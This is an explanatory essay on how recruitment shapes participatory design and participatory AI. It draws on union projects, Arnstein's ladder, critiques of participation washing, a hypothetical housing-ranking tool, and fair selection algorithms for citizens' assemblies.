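# How recruitment shapes who takes part in participatory design, who controls the design, and what machine learning models learn

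## Participatory design, recruitment and machine learning

Participatory design means designing a technology with the people who will use it or be affected by it. It began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, when trade unions and researchers worked together on the computer systems that employers were bringing into factories and offices. Designers have since used it in hospitals, libraries and city planning, and in machine learning, where software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Using participatory methods to build machine learning systems is called participatory AI.

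Every project of this kind depends on recruitment, which means identifying, reaching and engaging the people who will take part. The early union projects could draw on an organisation that already had members, elected officers and a voice in the workplace. A company or public office that wants to hear from "the public" usually starts with much less. Someone has to decide whom to ask and choose a recruitment route, which is the channel used to reach people, such as an organisation, an advertisement, a personal contact, an event or a random draw.

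### The Scandinavian union projects

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union, the largest union in the country, decided at its annual meeting to start its own research on computers at work. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) describes the result as Norway's first major research project run by a union without the employers. The work lasted from January 1971 until shortly before the summer of 1973, according to *User Participation and Democracy* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1995).

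Under the original, conventional plan, two researchers and two staff members of the national union would study computerised planning systems, survey the union's goals and draw up demands, while local unions at four workplaces served as reference groups. Ehn recounts in *Scandinavian Design* that this failed because the union people could not apply the findings to daily work in the factories. The project then swapped the roles, so that local unions chose the problems and the researchers assisted them. Groups of members met for two or three hours at least twice a week. They began with a difficulty every worker knew, then moved on to the technical knowledge they needed to deal with it. One group evaluated its company's planning systems, including one still under development, and another drafted proposals for reorganising an assembly line.

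The best-known results were agreements between unions and employers about new technology. Bjerknes and Bratteteig date the first of these to 1973, Ehn to early 1974. A national agreement followed in April 1975. It obliged management to inform workers' representatives of decisions before putting them into effect, in language a non-specialist could follow, and gave the representatives access to the systems' documentation. Workers elected "data shop stewards", a new kind of union representative, under it. Little of this was design in the ordinary sense. Vines, Clarke and colleagues observe in *Configuring Participation* that the early projects mainly equipped workers and union officials to bargain with management.

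The bargaining rested on a moral principle, which Vines and colleagues take from the researchers Carroll and Rosson, that the people a design will affect most directly ought to have "a substantive say" in the outcome. Bjerknes and Bratteteig list more practical reasons for involving users: designers gain better knowledge, and staff have more realistic expectations and resist less. The reason matters for recruitment because an employer who only wants knowledge can hand-pick a few skilled and agreeable workers, whereas the moral principle also calls for including people who have a lot to lose and are likely to object.

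A Swedish case from the same decade shows what an organisation could add. In 1974 the state railway announced a computer system for its locomotive repair shop in Örebro. The system would break each repair into tiny timed steps (fetch these tools, crawl into position, remove the cotter pin) and issue them to the workers as instructions. Management set up project groups and gave the union at least one seat in each. After two years the union was unhappy with how little information and influence it had. Ehn calls its chances of shaping the system through those seats "more or less illusory", because the basic question of how the shop would plan its work never reached the agenda. In March 1976 the union formed its own investigation group, with 14 participants and outside researchers as advisers. The group concluded that the system had to stop until the two sides had agreed on rules for its design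 and use. The national union backed the demand, and management officially accepted it. Repair workers did the design work in practice in the new planning groups that followed.

Ehn took part in this research, so his account is an insider's. A later evaluation that he cites also credits a new managing director whose ideas about efficient organisation largely matched the union's. Even so, the union gained influence only once it had its own inquiry, its own experts and the backing of a national organisation, although its people had taken part from the start.

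*Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011) describes how the Swedish projects benefited from strong unions, friendly governments and public money, including a research centre that the state financed through a tax on employers' wage bills. However, employers kept the final decision under Sweden's codetermination law, which required them to negotiate over major changes but let them decide when talks failed. And a union did not represent everyone a system affected. UTOPIA, a Nordic project of the 1980s, designed newspaper technology with the graphic workers' union. Bjerknes and Bratteteig criticise it for supporting that union's members at the expense of others in the composing room, among them the women who typed in journalists' copy.

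A recruited individual usually has no members to answer to, no experts to call on, no right to see documents and no way to delay the work. The term "participatory design" has also become looser. Wacnik, Daly and Verma (2024), in *Participatory Design*, describe it as an umbrella term for projects that engage people to very different degrees. Designers now find participants through emails, posters and professional networks, and sometimes a manager tells employees to attend.

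### Who counts as affected, and who decides

Suppose a city housing office plans a tool that ranks applicants for subsidised flats. A model trained on past applications will give each new applicant a score, and caseworkers will offer flats from the top of the list down.

The caseworkers are the users because they operate the system. Each applicant is a decision subject, a person about whom a system makes or informs decisions. The impacted community is the group of people whose lives a system affects, whether or not they use it. Here it includes the applicants, the children who would live in the flats, and arguably people in bad housing who gave up halfway through the form. Recruiters have to decide whom to count in this community. If the office recruits from its waiting list, it excludes the people who gave up on the form.

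Design control is the power to decide what developers build, how it works, and whether to build or use it at all. It comes in degrees, and the best-known account of them is Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had advised the United States housing department on Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods, and sorted what officials called participation in that and similar programmes into eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to "educate" or "cure" residents. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, residents can hear, speak and advise, but officials make the final decision. On the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, residents negotiate as equals, hold most of the votes, or run the programme themselves.

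Recruitment already matters on this ladder. Arnstein's example of placation is a board with a few hand-picked poor residents. If those residents answer to no constituency and the established powers hold most of the seats, the established powers can easily outvote them. Partnership works best, in Arnstein's judgement, where the community has an organised power base, money to pay its leaders, and the means to hire and fire its own technicians. Philadelphia came close to meeting these conditions. Residents there protested when the city asked them to endorse a finished application of more than 400 pages, and they rewrote the section on participation. Their organisation ended up with five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for staff and other costs, and the power to hold back any plan until the two sides had settled their differences. About fifteen of the first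 75 Model Cities reached some significant sharing of power, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the city to share it. Arnstein chose these cases to illustrate a typology, so they cannot separate the effect of being organised from that of being angry or well funded.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) condenses Arnstein's ladder and a good deal of later work into four levels of participation for AI: consult, include, collaborate and own. In the housing example, these levels might look like this.

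| Level | What the recruited applicants do | What the housing office still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank criteria such as overcrowding, illness and time on the list in a survey | Which criteria appear, and whether to follow the ranking |
| Include | Meet to discuss several scoring schemes that the office has drawn up | Which schemes are open to discussion, and the final choice |
| Collaborate | Draft candidate schemes together with the developers | The budget, the timetable and the decision to have a tool at all |
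| Own | Set the procedure, choose the scheme and decide whether to have a tool | Whatever the applicants delegate to it |

Delgado and colleagues use the scale to describe projects, not to argue that every project should reach the top. They also ask why a project seeks participation, what is open to discussion, who takes part and in what form. A project can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, a workshop may be lively but cover only the colours of the screen.

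### What a participant can decide at each stage

Work on a model starts when someone chooses what it should predict. The housing office could predict which applicants will pay their rent on time, or which will come to harm if they wait another year, and the two models would rank different families first. People recruited this early can argue about the aim. They can also argue that a points system on paper would be enough, unless the organisers have already defined the project as an AI project.

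Then the office collects data. Old files hold what past caseworkers thought worth writing down. Participants can point out what is missing or misleading, and can say whether the office may use their records. Most people whose data end up in models never get that choice. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, still count them as participants. Their example is ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures taken by hundreds of thousands of people and gathered from the open web. Anyone whose photograph is in it has contributed to the many image classifiers that build on it. Sloane and colleagues say such work often happens without consent, acknowledgement or pay.

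The next step is annotation, in which people label examples for a model to learn from. Recruited annotators might read old housing files and mark each one urgent or not urgent. They choose the label for each file, but somebody else has usually written the instructions, chosen the two categories and decided what to do when annotators disagree.

In training, software adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. The choices around that calculation include the features (the facts about an applicant that the model may use), the objective (the quantity that the software drives up or down) and the threshold (the score above which a case counts as urgent). Delgado and colleagues name all three as choices that participants could help to make, and none of them requires programming skill. Suppose the applicants say that missing a real emergency is five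 times as bad as raising a false alarm. The developers can write this down directly:

cost = 5 × missed emergencies + 1 × false alarms

If the model's scores are accurate probabilities, the policy that minimises the expected harm from mistakes is to flag every applicant whose chance of being in an emergency exceeds one in six. If the applicants had judged the two mistakes equally bad, the cut-off would have been one in two.

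Preference feedback applies to systems that write text. If the office adds a chatbot to explain its decisions, raters can compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The developers use many such choices to fine-tune the chatbot, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, so that it gives more answers of the preferred kind. A rater can favour a blunt answer over an evasive one, but the developers normally decide which questions come up and how much weight each rater's choice gets relative to the others.

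Evaluation tests the model on cases that the developers kept out of training. Participants can ask for results by group, which may matter a great deal. A model that is right about 94% of the time for nine-tenths of applicants, but only half the time for the rest, is still right 90% of the time overall. Participants can also set the standard the model must meet to pass. If the office only invites them to report problems, it can still release the tool anyway.

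Once the tool is deployed, it affects real applicants, and someone must decide when a caseworker may overrule the ranking, how an applicant can appeal, and what would make the office withdraw the tool. A participant whose role ended with a workshop a year earlier has no part in these decisions. The Norwegian shop stewards, by contrast, had a continuing right to information.

### A claim with three links

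Recruitment matters because it decides who takes part and affects whether impacted communities share control of the design. It also affects the trained model's values (what it treats as urgent, toxic or helpful) and how well the model performs for different groups of people.

Each link between recruitment and what a model learns needs its own evidence. To learn who takes part, a researcher has to compare the participants with the whole impacted community and account for self-selection, the difference between those who accept an invitation and those who do not. Arnstein reports an early example, a 1968 government staff study which found that most Model Cities agencies were not working with groups that genuinely represented their neighbourhoods. The participants came more from the upwardly mobile working class, and Arnstein thought their consent was unlikely to reflect the views of the unemployed,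 the young or the very poor.

Counting participants does not establish who held power, however. In Örebro, union members sat in management's project groups throughout the two years in which they had little influence. Establishing who controlled the design requires knowing who set the agenda, what changed because participants asked for it, and who could have stopped the project.

Measuring how recruitment affects a model requires comparing models that differ only in whose judgements they were trained on. A hypothetical example shows why recruitment may or may not matter. Suppose that annotators who have lived in overcrowded flats would mark a certain file urgent 80% of the time, and other annotators 30% of the time. If a share p of a large panel has lived that way, the expected proportion of "urgent" labels is 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p), which exceeds one half when p exceeds 0.4. Under majority voting,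 raising that share from 30% to 50% would therefore change the training label from "not urgent" to "urgent". But if both groups would mark the file urgent 80% of the time, recruiting more of either group would not change the label.

The annotators in this example could change the model but had no control over the design, since the office chose the categories and the voting rule. Conversely, a community with full control may decide that it does not want a ranking tool, and then there is no model to measure for values or accuracy.

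## The argument that recruitment configures participation

The idea that recruitment is itself an act of design comes largely from Vines and colleagues, who presented it in 2013 at CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction. A search for the word "participatory" in the previous year's proceedings had returned 115 papers and abstracts, and the researcher John Carroll had asked for some "policing" of the term. Vines and colleagues were happy for the term to spread, but they worried that researchers claimed to share control with users and did not report how much they and their funders had already decided.

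Vines and colleagues start from the design theorist Johan Redström's idea that designers turn people into users. Someone who designs a ticket machine, for example, also decides in effect what sort of person will use it and what that person will try to do. Vines and colleagues apply this idea to workshops. When researchers choose a problem, a venue, a method and some people, they design the experience of taking part before anyone takes part, which the paper calls "configuring participation". These choices limit what participants can contribute, since people mostly respond to the questions and materials in front of them. Organisers can therefore run friendly, sincere workshops and still get results that they largely fixed in advance.

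Vines and colleagues do not try to isolate recruitment from the other choices in their argument, but their examples make a rough separation possible.

### Who starts a project and who gains from it

Funders and senior academics have often settled the topic, and the kind of person they want, before the first invitation goes out. The funder writes a call for proposals, senior academics write a grant proposal, and researchers usually contact the participants after that.

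The website OpenIDEO invites anyone to help solve social problems, but according to Vines and colleagues, such sites mostly attract designers, consultants and business people, and OpenIDEO encourages this by using terms such as "conceptualisation" and "realisation" for the stages of each challenge. One challenge asked how to restore life to cities and regions in economic decline. People living in those places could join, but nobody sought them out. Members posted ideas, commented and voted to choose the winners. Companies including Nokia and Barclays sponsored challenges and probably used some of the better ideas.

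Vines and colleagues do not break down the members by occupation, so this observation is only plausible. It also mixes the effect of how people heard about OpenIDEO with the effect of the language the site used. If OpenIDEO had advertised in job centres but kept its vocabulary, many of the new arrivals might have left at the first stage. Plain language alone would not have reached people who had never heard of the site.

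In the lead author's own project, the team wanted to learn from older people's experiences and recruited members of an existing advocacy and research panel. The researchers did not know that these people had been taking part in university studies for over 20 years, mostly on how memory changes in later life. For some time the participants suspected that the researchers were testing them. When the team gave them packs of design activities to take home, they called the packs "homework" and completed everything in them.

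Here the recruitment route affected what people contributed as well as who took part. Someone recruited through a library notice might have left half the pack blank, and the designers might have learned something from the blanks. Vines and colleagues also doubted that people with two decades' experience of universities could represent the older people whom research usually misses. However, the team never gave the same packs to newcomers, so nobody knows how much of the diligence came from the panel's history, from politeness or from the packs.

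Researchers get data and publications from participatory design, and can say that a feature came from their "co-designers", though they seldom list these benefits. Published accounts rarely report what the participants got.

### Taking part without knowing it

In 2007 Google opened GOOG-411, a free telephone directory of businesses, when existing services were relatively expensive. Its main purpose was to collect a large database of voices for speech recognition, and Google closed the service once it had one. People who called to get a phone number were also helping to build voice search.

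Vines and colleagues count these callers as participants, though unwitting ones. They borrow the distinction from a street game called *Uncle Roy All Around You*, in which some onlookers knew they were watching a performance and others, walking to work, did not. On this view, participation comes in degrees, and a single workshop may contain several.

In *Power to the People?*, a study of the history of participation and of three AI projects, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) take the opposite view, that people participate only if they know they are participating. If the callers count as participants, Google may have owed them an explanation or a payment. If they do not, Google cannot cite millions of calls as evidence that the public helped to design its products. Both points seem right, but under either definition, almost anyone with a telephone could contribute to GOOG-411 and no caller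 had a say in what Google made from the recordings.

### Who has the last word

Vines and colleagues use an artwork, *humanaquarium*, as their example of control. Two musicians performed inside a box with a transparent, touch-sensitive front, and passers-by who touched it changed the sound and the images projected behind the players. A third member of the group posed as an audience member and showed people what to do. Over a year, the musicians learned that an expressive performance scared off shyer visitors, and they adapted.

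The piece was incomplete without visitors, who affected how it sounded, but they could vary only what the artists had made variable, and the artists decided what the finished work would be. Vines and colleagues see researchers in much the same position as the artists, because researchers organise the activities, steer the discussion, make the recordings and choose which remarks go into the report. They do not want researchers to deny this control, because designers have expertise and judgement of their own. They ask researchers to publish their agendas, to let people take part as much or as little as they like, and to let participants help choose the methods.

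GOOG-411 and *humanaquarium* involved hardly any selection. Anybody could call the number or touch the glass, and Google and the artists still kept control. The examples therefore support the broad claim that organisers' choices shape participation, but they give little reason to think that better recruitment alone would move control to anyone else.

### Being included and having power

Suppose the city housing office sets up a panel of nine voting members to decide how its tool will rank applicants. Five are staff who vote together. The office can fill the other four seats with landlords, charity workers or applicants, but its choice won't change the result of any vote unless someone persuades a staff member to vote differently. If one staff seat went to an applicant instead, five applicants who agreed among themselves would win every vote. Recruitment only affects who fills the four seats,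 because the office wrote the rule that sets their number.

Leaving the applicants out removes their direct say, so they cannot raise a problem that nobody else has noticed or try to persuade the staff. They may still have influence through a councillor, a court or a protest. An invitation is therefore not enough to give a group power, and a group with other means of pressure may not need one.

A more exact test is to list the decisions and ask who made each one. *Disentangling power and decision-making in participatory design* (Bratteteig and Wagner, 2012) does this for an urban planning project, covering large and small decisions and "non-decisions". It traces power to several sources, including expert knowledge, the allocation of resources and the interpretation of what people say. *Design decisions and the sharing of power in PD* (Bratteteig and Wagner, 2014) divides design into creating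 choices, selecting among them, making them concrete and evaluating the result. In the housing example, an applicant might help select a scoring scheme after the developers had created all the options. Whether to rank people by software at all could be a non-decision if the office had signed the contract before the panel first met.

The union members in management's project groups at Örebro took part but had little influence. This one clear case refutes the claim that inclusion brings power, without any need for measurement. But conceptual work cannot establish how often participants get their way, or how much a different recruitment route would have changed a result, which requires comparing projects.

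Villari and Scupelli (2026), in *Reframing Participation*, introduce ten papers from that year's Participatory Design Conference and argue that inclusion can fail not only "at the door" but also later, through what organisers accept as a contribution and what burdens they expect participants to bear. One paper concerns people in Brussels care homes who have late-stage dementia or profound disabilities and cannot speak. The researchers did not notice one resident's habit of counting until they brought in plastic rings to handle. An ordinary interview would have included this person but learned nothing from them. In another project, an LGBTQ+ coalition in rural Utah agreed that members could take part through chat messages, emojis or silence. These small qualitative studies, written by the people who ran the projects, show that the format of participation can exclude someone who has been recruited,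 but they do not show how common that is.

### Work, consultation and justice

The critics of participation in machine learning go further than Vines and colleagues, because they doubt that more candid and flexible workshops would solve the problem. Sloane and colleagues distinguish three forms of participation, each with a different relationship between participants and the system's owners.

Participation as work includes the photographers whose pictures are in ImageNet, paid annotators, and web users who identify pictures to prove that they are human. Birhane and colleagues report that ImageNet's makers recruited more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries, but the workers' job was to check and filter about 14 million images. In the 2022 version of their paper, Sloane and colleagues add a case in which recruiters tried to correct an imbalance. Google sent contractors into the streets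 to collect selfies from members of minority groups, offering small rewards for a signature on a consent form. Such a collection could make face recognition more accurate for those groups, but it gave the people in the pictures no say over whether or where anyone should use the technology.

Consultation is short-term participation, such as a workshop or an online call for ideas. Sloane and colleagues complain that the experts who run these events often do not know how to find the right people, and that workshops can become a performance where cities require them before granting a permit. Participation as justice means long partnerships that aim to change the conditions behind the harm. Sloane and colleagues include activism here, such as that of a Brooklyn residents' association that resisted a potentially harmful technology without needing to be recruited.

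Sloane and colleagues call the danger "participation washing", in which organisers use people's involvement to legitimise something those people had little real influence over. They also give an economic reason to expect it. Software makes money when a company can sell it in new places at little extra cost, whereas participation is tied to a particular place. If a firm built the housing tool with applicants in one city and then sold it to forty others, applicants in those forty would live with priorities that strangers had chosen. Recruiting again in each city would add the expense that selling at scale is supposed to avoid. Good recruitment at the start may therefore matter less with every sale. Sloane and colleagues do not test this argument with figures, and a firm could in principle budget for recruiting in each city, as they recommend.

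### Co-optation and the power to invite

Co-optation occurs when an institution takes over people's participation for its own ends. Birhane and colleagues trace it to British rule in Africa in the 1920s, when colonial governments enforced their orders through local chiefs and cited the chiefs' involvement as a sign of legitimacy. Arnstein made a similar complaint with a French student poster that conjugates "to participate", starting with "I participate" and "you participate" and ending with "they profit".

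Two of Birhane and colleagues' cases show that the danger remains even when a community recruits itself. One is Masakhane, an online community working on African languages, which drew over 400 participants from more than 20 countries. It set no entry requirements, voted on its meeting agendas and produced 46 translation benchmarks, mostly from English into 39 African languages. Its members ran the project, but because they shared the results, a company with more computing power could use that work to build products that bring the speakers little benefit.

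In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build speech recognition. They then withheld the recordings from companies and wrote rules requiring any technology built on the recordings to primarily benefit Māori people. Both communities had broad participation and controlled their own process, but they differed in who controlled the data afterwards.

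Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, locate the problem one step earlier, in the power to invite. They draw on a theory in political philosophy that a person is unfree when subject to someone else's arbitrary will, even a kind one. People may live well under a benevolent dictator, but they have no guarantee that it will last. Developers hold this kind of arbitrary power when they can decide whom to invite, which suggestions to use and when to stop listening. The people they leave out cannot demand a place. Recruitment is therefore part of control over the design, even when the person doing the inviting, sometimes called a participation broker, chooses fairly.

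Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to give participation "teeth". It would require an independent person trained in stakeholder inclusion to advise on whom to invite. Developers would have to publish what participants said and how they used it, and participants could contest the result. Maas and Moreno Inglés contrast this with the European Union's AI Act, whose preamble calls for providers to involve outside stakeholders only "when relevant". Even voluntary participation seems limited in commercial laboratories. *Going public* (2023), a study of such labs, found that they involved participants piecemeal and gave them no power to make decisions.

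### A structural explanation from three American cases

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) try to explain why the problem persists after decades of criticism. Public agencies have to document participation, so they set up categories for it in advance, such as the number of meetings or the themes of comments. A suggestion about data security fits these categories, but a demand not to build the system doesn't, so it drops out of the record. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and look for it in 22 documents from three places.

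Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a tool that scores families when someone reports suspected child maltreatment. The county described community engagement as a priority and listed six meetings about the project. The stakeholders in its process evaluation include caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. No document shows an affected family taking part, which is a plain failure of recruitment.

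In Detroit, by contrast, civil rights groups opposed to police face recognition spoke at city council hearings. The police had signed a contract for the technology in 2017 without public input or the council's approval, and the groups organised against it for years. One speaker, Tawana Petty, objected that Detroit used the technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. In September 2020 the council voted to extend the contract anyway.

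Oakland's residents got further when, after a campaign against a surveillance centre, the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission. By law, the council can approve surveillance technology only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit the outcome to authority that existed outside the police department before any particular consultation began. But the commission can only make recommendations, and its nine volunteers had no full-time staff. A 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested.

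Together, the cases suggest that including affected people and giving them power are separate problems, but the evidence has weak points. Pandey and Saxena chose the cases for contrast, and Oakland also had experienced organisers and legal expertise, so the effect of the law is hard to isolate. Families could have attended meetings without appearing in the documents. The account of how Detroit councillors responded to Petty comes from a broadcaster's report of the session, which may have left out part of the exchange.

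### The case for keeping participation

Few of these critics want less participation. Birhane and colleagues argue that it should grow, because communities know things that developers do not, and they count collective refusal as a way of taking part. They also argue that a company's workshop cannot replace elections, legislation or courts, and that organisers always leave somebody out, typically the worst-off, who may have little time, low literacy or no contact with the right networks.

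The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich is more sceptical. As Maas and Moreno Inglés report his view, participation is slow and expensive and may produce worse decisions. These drawbacks would be justified if AI coerced people in new ways, but he thinks it does not. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people cannot opt out of systems that have become part of medicine, finance and the courts. This is a good reason for some kind of public control, but a weaker reason for involving people in each design project, since a legislature could also exercise that control. Himmelreich himself favours public deliberation about AI. Maas and Moreno Inglés partly address his concerns by asking for representative groups rather than everyone to take part.

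Another reply is that participation should start earlier. *The urban right to AI* (2026) accepts that people tend to find participation tokenistic when it starts after developers have fixed the objectives and the data. It proposes involving residents when a city commissions or buys a system, while the city can still change the specification or decline to buy.

Scholars of participatory design have largely accepted the criticism. In *Contemporary Participatory Design*, Smith, Huybrechts and colleagues (2025) survey a decade of the field's work and put "politicising" first among four aims for its future, by which they mean rebalancing power and including people whom earlier technologies shut out. They admit that many projects are small-scale mutual learning, and ask how such projects could achieve social justice. Part of their answer is to stay longer and to work on institutions as well as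 products. Their example is a Danish programme that spent a decade working with pupils, teachers, municipalities and politicians and contributed to a national curriculum on understanding technology. The programme is based at Smith's own university, so this is partly an insider account.

Pandey and Saxena say they would be proved wrong by one public AI system over which a well-run design process gave a community real control without outside legal authority. They found none in the literature they reviewed. The Danish programme does not qualify, because it changed what schools teach and not how an agency uses a system. The Māori project falls outside the test because no public agency ran it, but the speakers did have a source of power other than a city ordinance, since they held recordings that companies wanted and could refuse to hand them over.

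## Who accepts an invitation to take part

Even organisers who want a fair cross-section of a community depend on who says yes, and some groups decline more often than others. Suppose a group makes up a share p of the people invited, a fraction a of its members accept, and a fraction b of everyone else accepts. If the organisers then draw the panel at random from those who accepted, the group's expected share of it is

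p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose the city housing office invites 10,000 residents to take part, and 1,000 of them (10%) live in overcrowded flats. If 2% of those 1,000 accept and 5% of the others do, the office gets 20 participants from overcrowded flats and 450 others. People in overcrowded flats then make up about 4.3% of participants (20 of 470), less than half their share of the invitations.

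On a panel of 40, that comes to 1.7 people on average instead of 4, and roughly one panel in six would have none. A panel of 1,000 would have about 43 instead of 100. The larger panel has the same bias but less random variation, so the office could become very confident in a wrong result.

The group's share of the volunteers depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates, so a payment that doubled both rates would leave the share at 4.3%. The office could instead send about 22% of its letters to overcrowded households, which would raise the group's share to 10% if the acceptance rates stayed the same. But it would need to know those rates, and which households are overcrowded, before sending the letters.

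### Random invitations, quotas and a second draw

Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents discuss a policy question and usually make recommendations, have a standard way of correcting for differences in who accepts an invitation. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the two stages. Organisers send thousands of invitations at random, and the people who accept form a pool. The organisers then draw the panel at random from the pool, subject to quotas. These usually cover gender, age, education and other traits relevant to the topic, roughly in proportion to the population. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

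In the housing example, a quota would reserve four of the 40 seats for people in overcrowded flats. Each of the 20 volunteers from that group would have a 20% chance of a seat, compared with 8% for each of the 450 other volunteers. The second draw uses unequal chances to offset the unequal response to the letters, so both groups end up with one seat for every 250 invitations.

Sometimes organisers also have to choose which places to send invitations to. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) develops two algorithms for this step and tests them on data from a German assembly on nutrition. People in cities that are not drawn never receive an invitation to accept or refuse.

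A single quota is easy to meet, but with six or seven, every volunteer counts towards several at once, and even finding one valid panel is computationally hard. Older algorithms added people one by one, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. This usually produced a valid panel but did not control each volunteer's chance of selection.

Flanigan and colleagues designed an algorithm to make those chances as equal as the quotas allow. It holds a lottery between complete panels, so a volunteer's chance of a seat is the combined probability of all the panels that include them. The fairest lottery is the one that makes the lowest chance anyone has as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on, a rule called leximin. The algorithm starts with a few valid panels and works out the fairest lottery over them. It then adds another valid panel that would make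 the lottery fairer, and repeats until no further panel would help. Finally, it draws one panel.

The researchers tested the algorithm on ten real assemblies run by six organisations in Europe and North America. For comparison, they ran the method previously used by the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits such panels, 10,000 times on each pool. These are four of the ten assemblies.

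| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, old method | Lowest chance, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (its largest panel in the study) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

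The old selection method effectively excluded some volunteers, except in MASS LBP's panel, where the quotas ruled out relatively few combinations of people. In the median assembly, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance of selection under the old method than the lowest chance anyone had under the new one. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used the new algorithm for more than 40 panels. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers converted the algorithm's output into 1,000 numbered panels and picked one with lottery machines, so that volunteers could check their own odds.

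The people whom the old method rarely picked had many traits that were over-represented in the pool. In a pool full of older graduates, for example, an older graduate competes for scarce seats under two quotas at once. Flanigan and colleagues considered whether such people made up for this by volunteering more often. In the typical assembly, the least likely volunteer's chance of selection was less than a hundredth of the average. To compensate, that person would have to accept invitations 100 times as often as the average citizen, which is impossible when 2–5% of people accept. The new algorithm therefore fixed an injustice, but mostly for the kind of person who is already inclined to volunteer.

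### What quotas leave out

A selection algorithm can choose only from people who accept the invitation. Quotas compensate for people who don't accept by giving more seats to volunteers who share the traits the quotas cover, but this works only if those volunteers also resemble the missing people in other ways.

Organisers seldom list distrust among the traits they try to balance. Suppose 30% of residents distrust the housing office and 1% of them accept its invitation, while 5% of the others accept. By the same formula, distrustful residents make up about 8% of the volunteers. If the pattern is the same across sex, age and education, the office can meet every quota exactly and still end up with about three distrustful people on a panel of 40 instead of twelve.

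An earlier paper by four of the same researchers, *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), found this weakness in simulations. The Sortition Foundation's method at the time gave the groups named in the quotas their proportional share but was not fair to individuals or to groups the quotas left out. Loosening the quotas made things worse for people who were unlikely to take part. The researchers argued for algorithms that control each person's chances directly. Flanigan and colleagues later conceded that the paper's model relied on assumptions that did not fit current practice.

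Adding a quota for trust would help only if the office knew how common distrust was in the whole city and volunteers answered the question honestly, which they may have a reason not to do. According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), volunteers can guarantee themselves a seat under the leximin rule by misreporting their traits, because the algorithm gives a very high chance to anyone with a rare and needed combination. An alternative is to keep the highest chance as low as possible, but that often leaves many people with no chance.

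Recruiters also have to find people to fill the quotas. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) describes a British citizens' panel about a technology that uses fibre-optic cables to detect vibrations. The recruiters used local relationships and advertised in local forums, and 48 people completed all three workshops, against a target of 40. The extra participants tended to come from higher social grades, while some quotas for lower grades went unfilled despite a high cash payment. One reason was that few poor postcodes were close to the cable in Hampshire. The panel had a good spread of education levels, so an organiser who checked only education would have missed the shortage of people from lower social grades.

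### Open websites and paid platforms

When anyone can join a study, nobody knows how many people saw the link and ignored it. The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when it must kill one of two groups, such as two elderly pedestrians or a passenger and a child. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports about 40 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Despite the study's size, its visitors were very unlike the public. About 70% were men and 28% women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. These figures cover only the 492,921 people, about a fifth of the total, who also chose to fill in an optional survey.

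Researchers can partly correct such a skew by weighting. If women gave 28% of the answers but make up half the population, each woman's answer counts about 1.8 times and each man's about 0.7 times. Awad and colleagues did this for their American respondents, using census data to divide people into 300 combinations of age, gender, income and education, 280 of which had respondents. Weighting changed the results little, apart from the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

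That is good evidence that those four traits did not distort the main American results. But, as Awad and colleagues point out, weighting assumes that the women who visited the site think like the women who did not. Many visitors probably came because of an interest in self-driving cars, which the census does not record. The sample may, as the researchers argue, be close to the connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to buy such cars early, but the dilemmas are largely about pedestrians, who can be killed by a car they would never have bought. Awad and colleagues tell policymakers not to treat the data as the final word and hope that governments will hold inclusive consultations.

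Paid platforms let researchers screen people by their traits before inviting them. Prolific, one of the biggest, supplied the participants for PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an interview study of transgender and non-binary software engineering students, shows that even a large platform can yield few participants. Of Prolific's 251,721 active users, 57 met the criteria, or about one in 4,400. Nine of them responded in five months, even after the researchers raised the pay to an average of £34 an hour.

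The count of 57 includes only users who disclosed their identity to Prolific, and the study gives no figure for the wider population, so the count does not prove that the platform has too few such students. But a researcher who wanted 40 participants could not have recruited them there at that response rate. Many studies on the platform would include nobody from this group, and readers could not tell this from the results.

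### Proportional panels and targeted recruitment

A citizens' assembly usually aims to include each group in proportion to its share of the population, though not every project that recruits participants has this goal. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* describes these assemblies as a microcosm of wider society, with roles that range from giving advice to making decisions. If a city asks how much of its budget should go to housing, everyone should be heard because everyone pays. Giving one group extra seats would be like giving its members extra votes. The same reasoning applies when a company consults the public on general rules for a chatbot.

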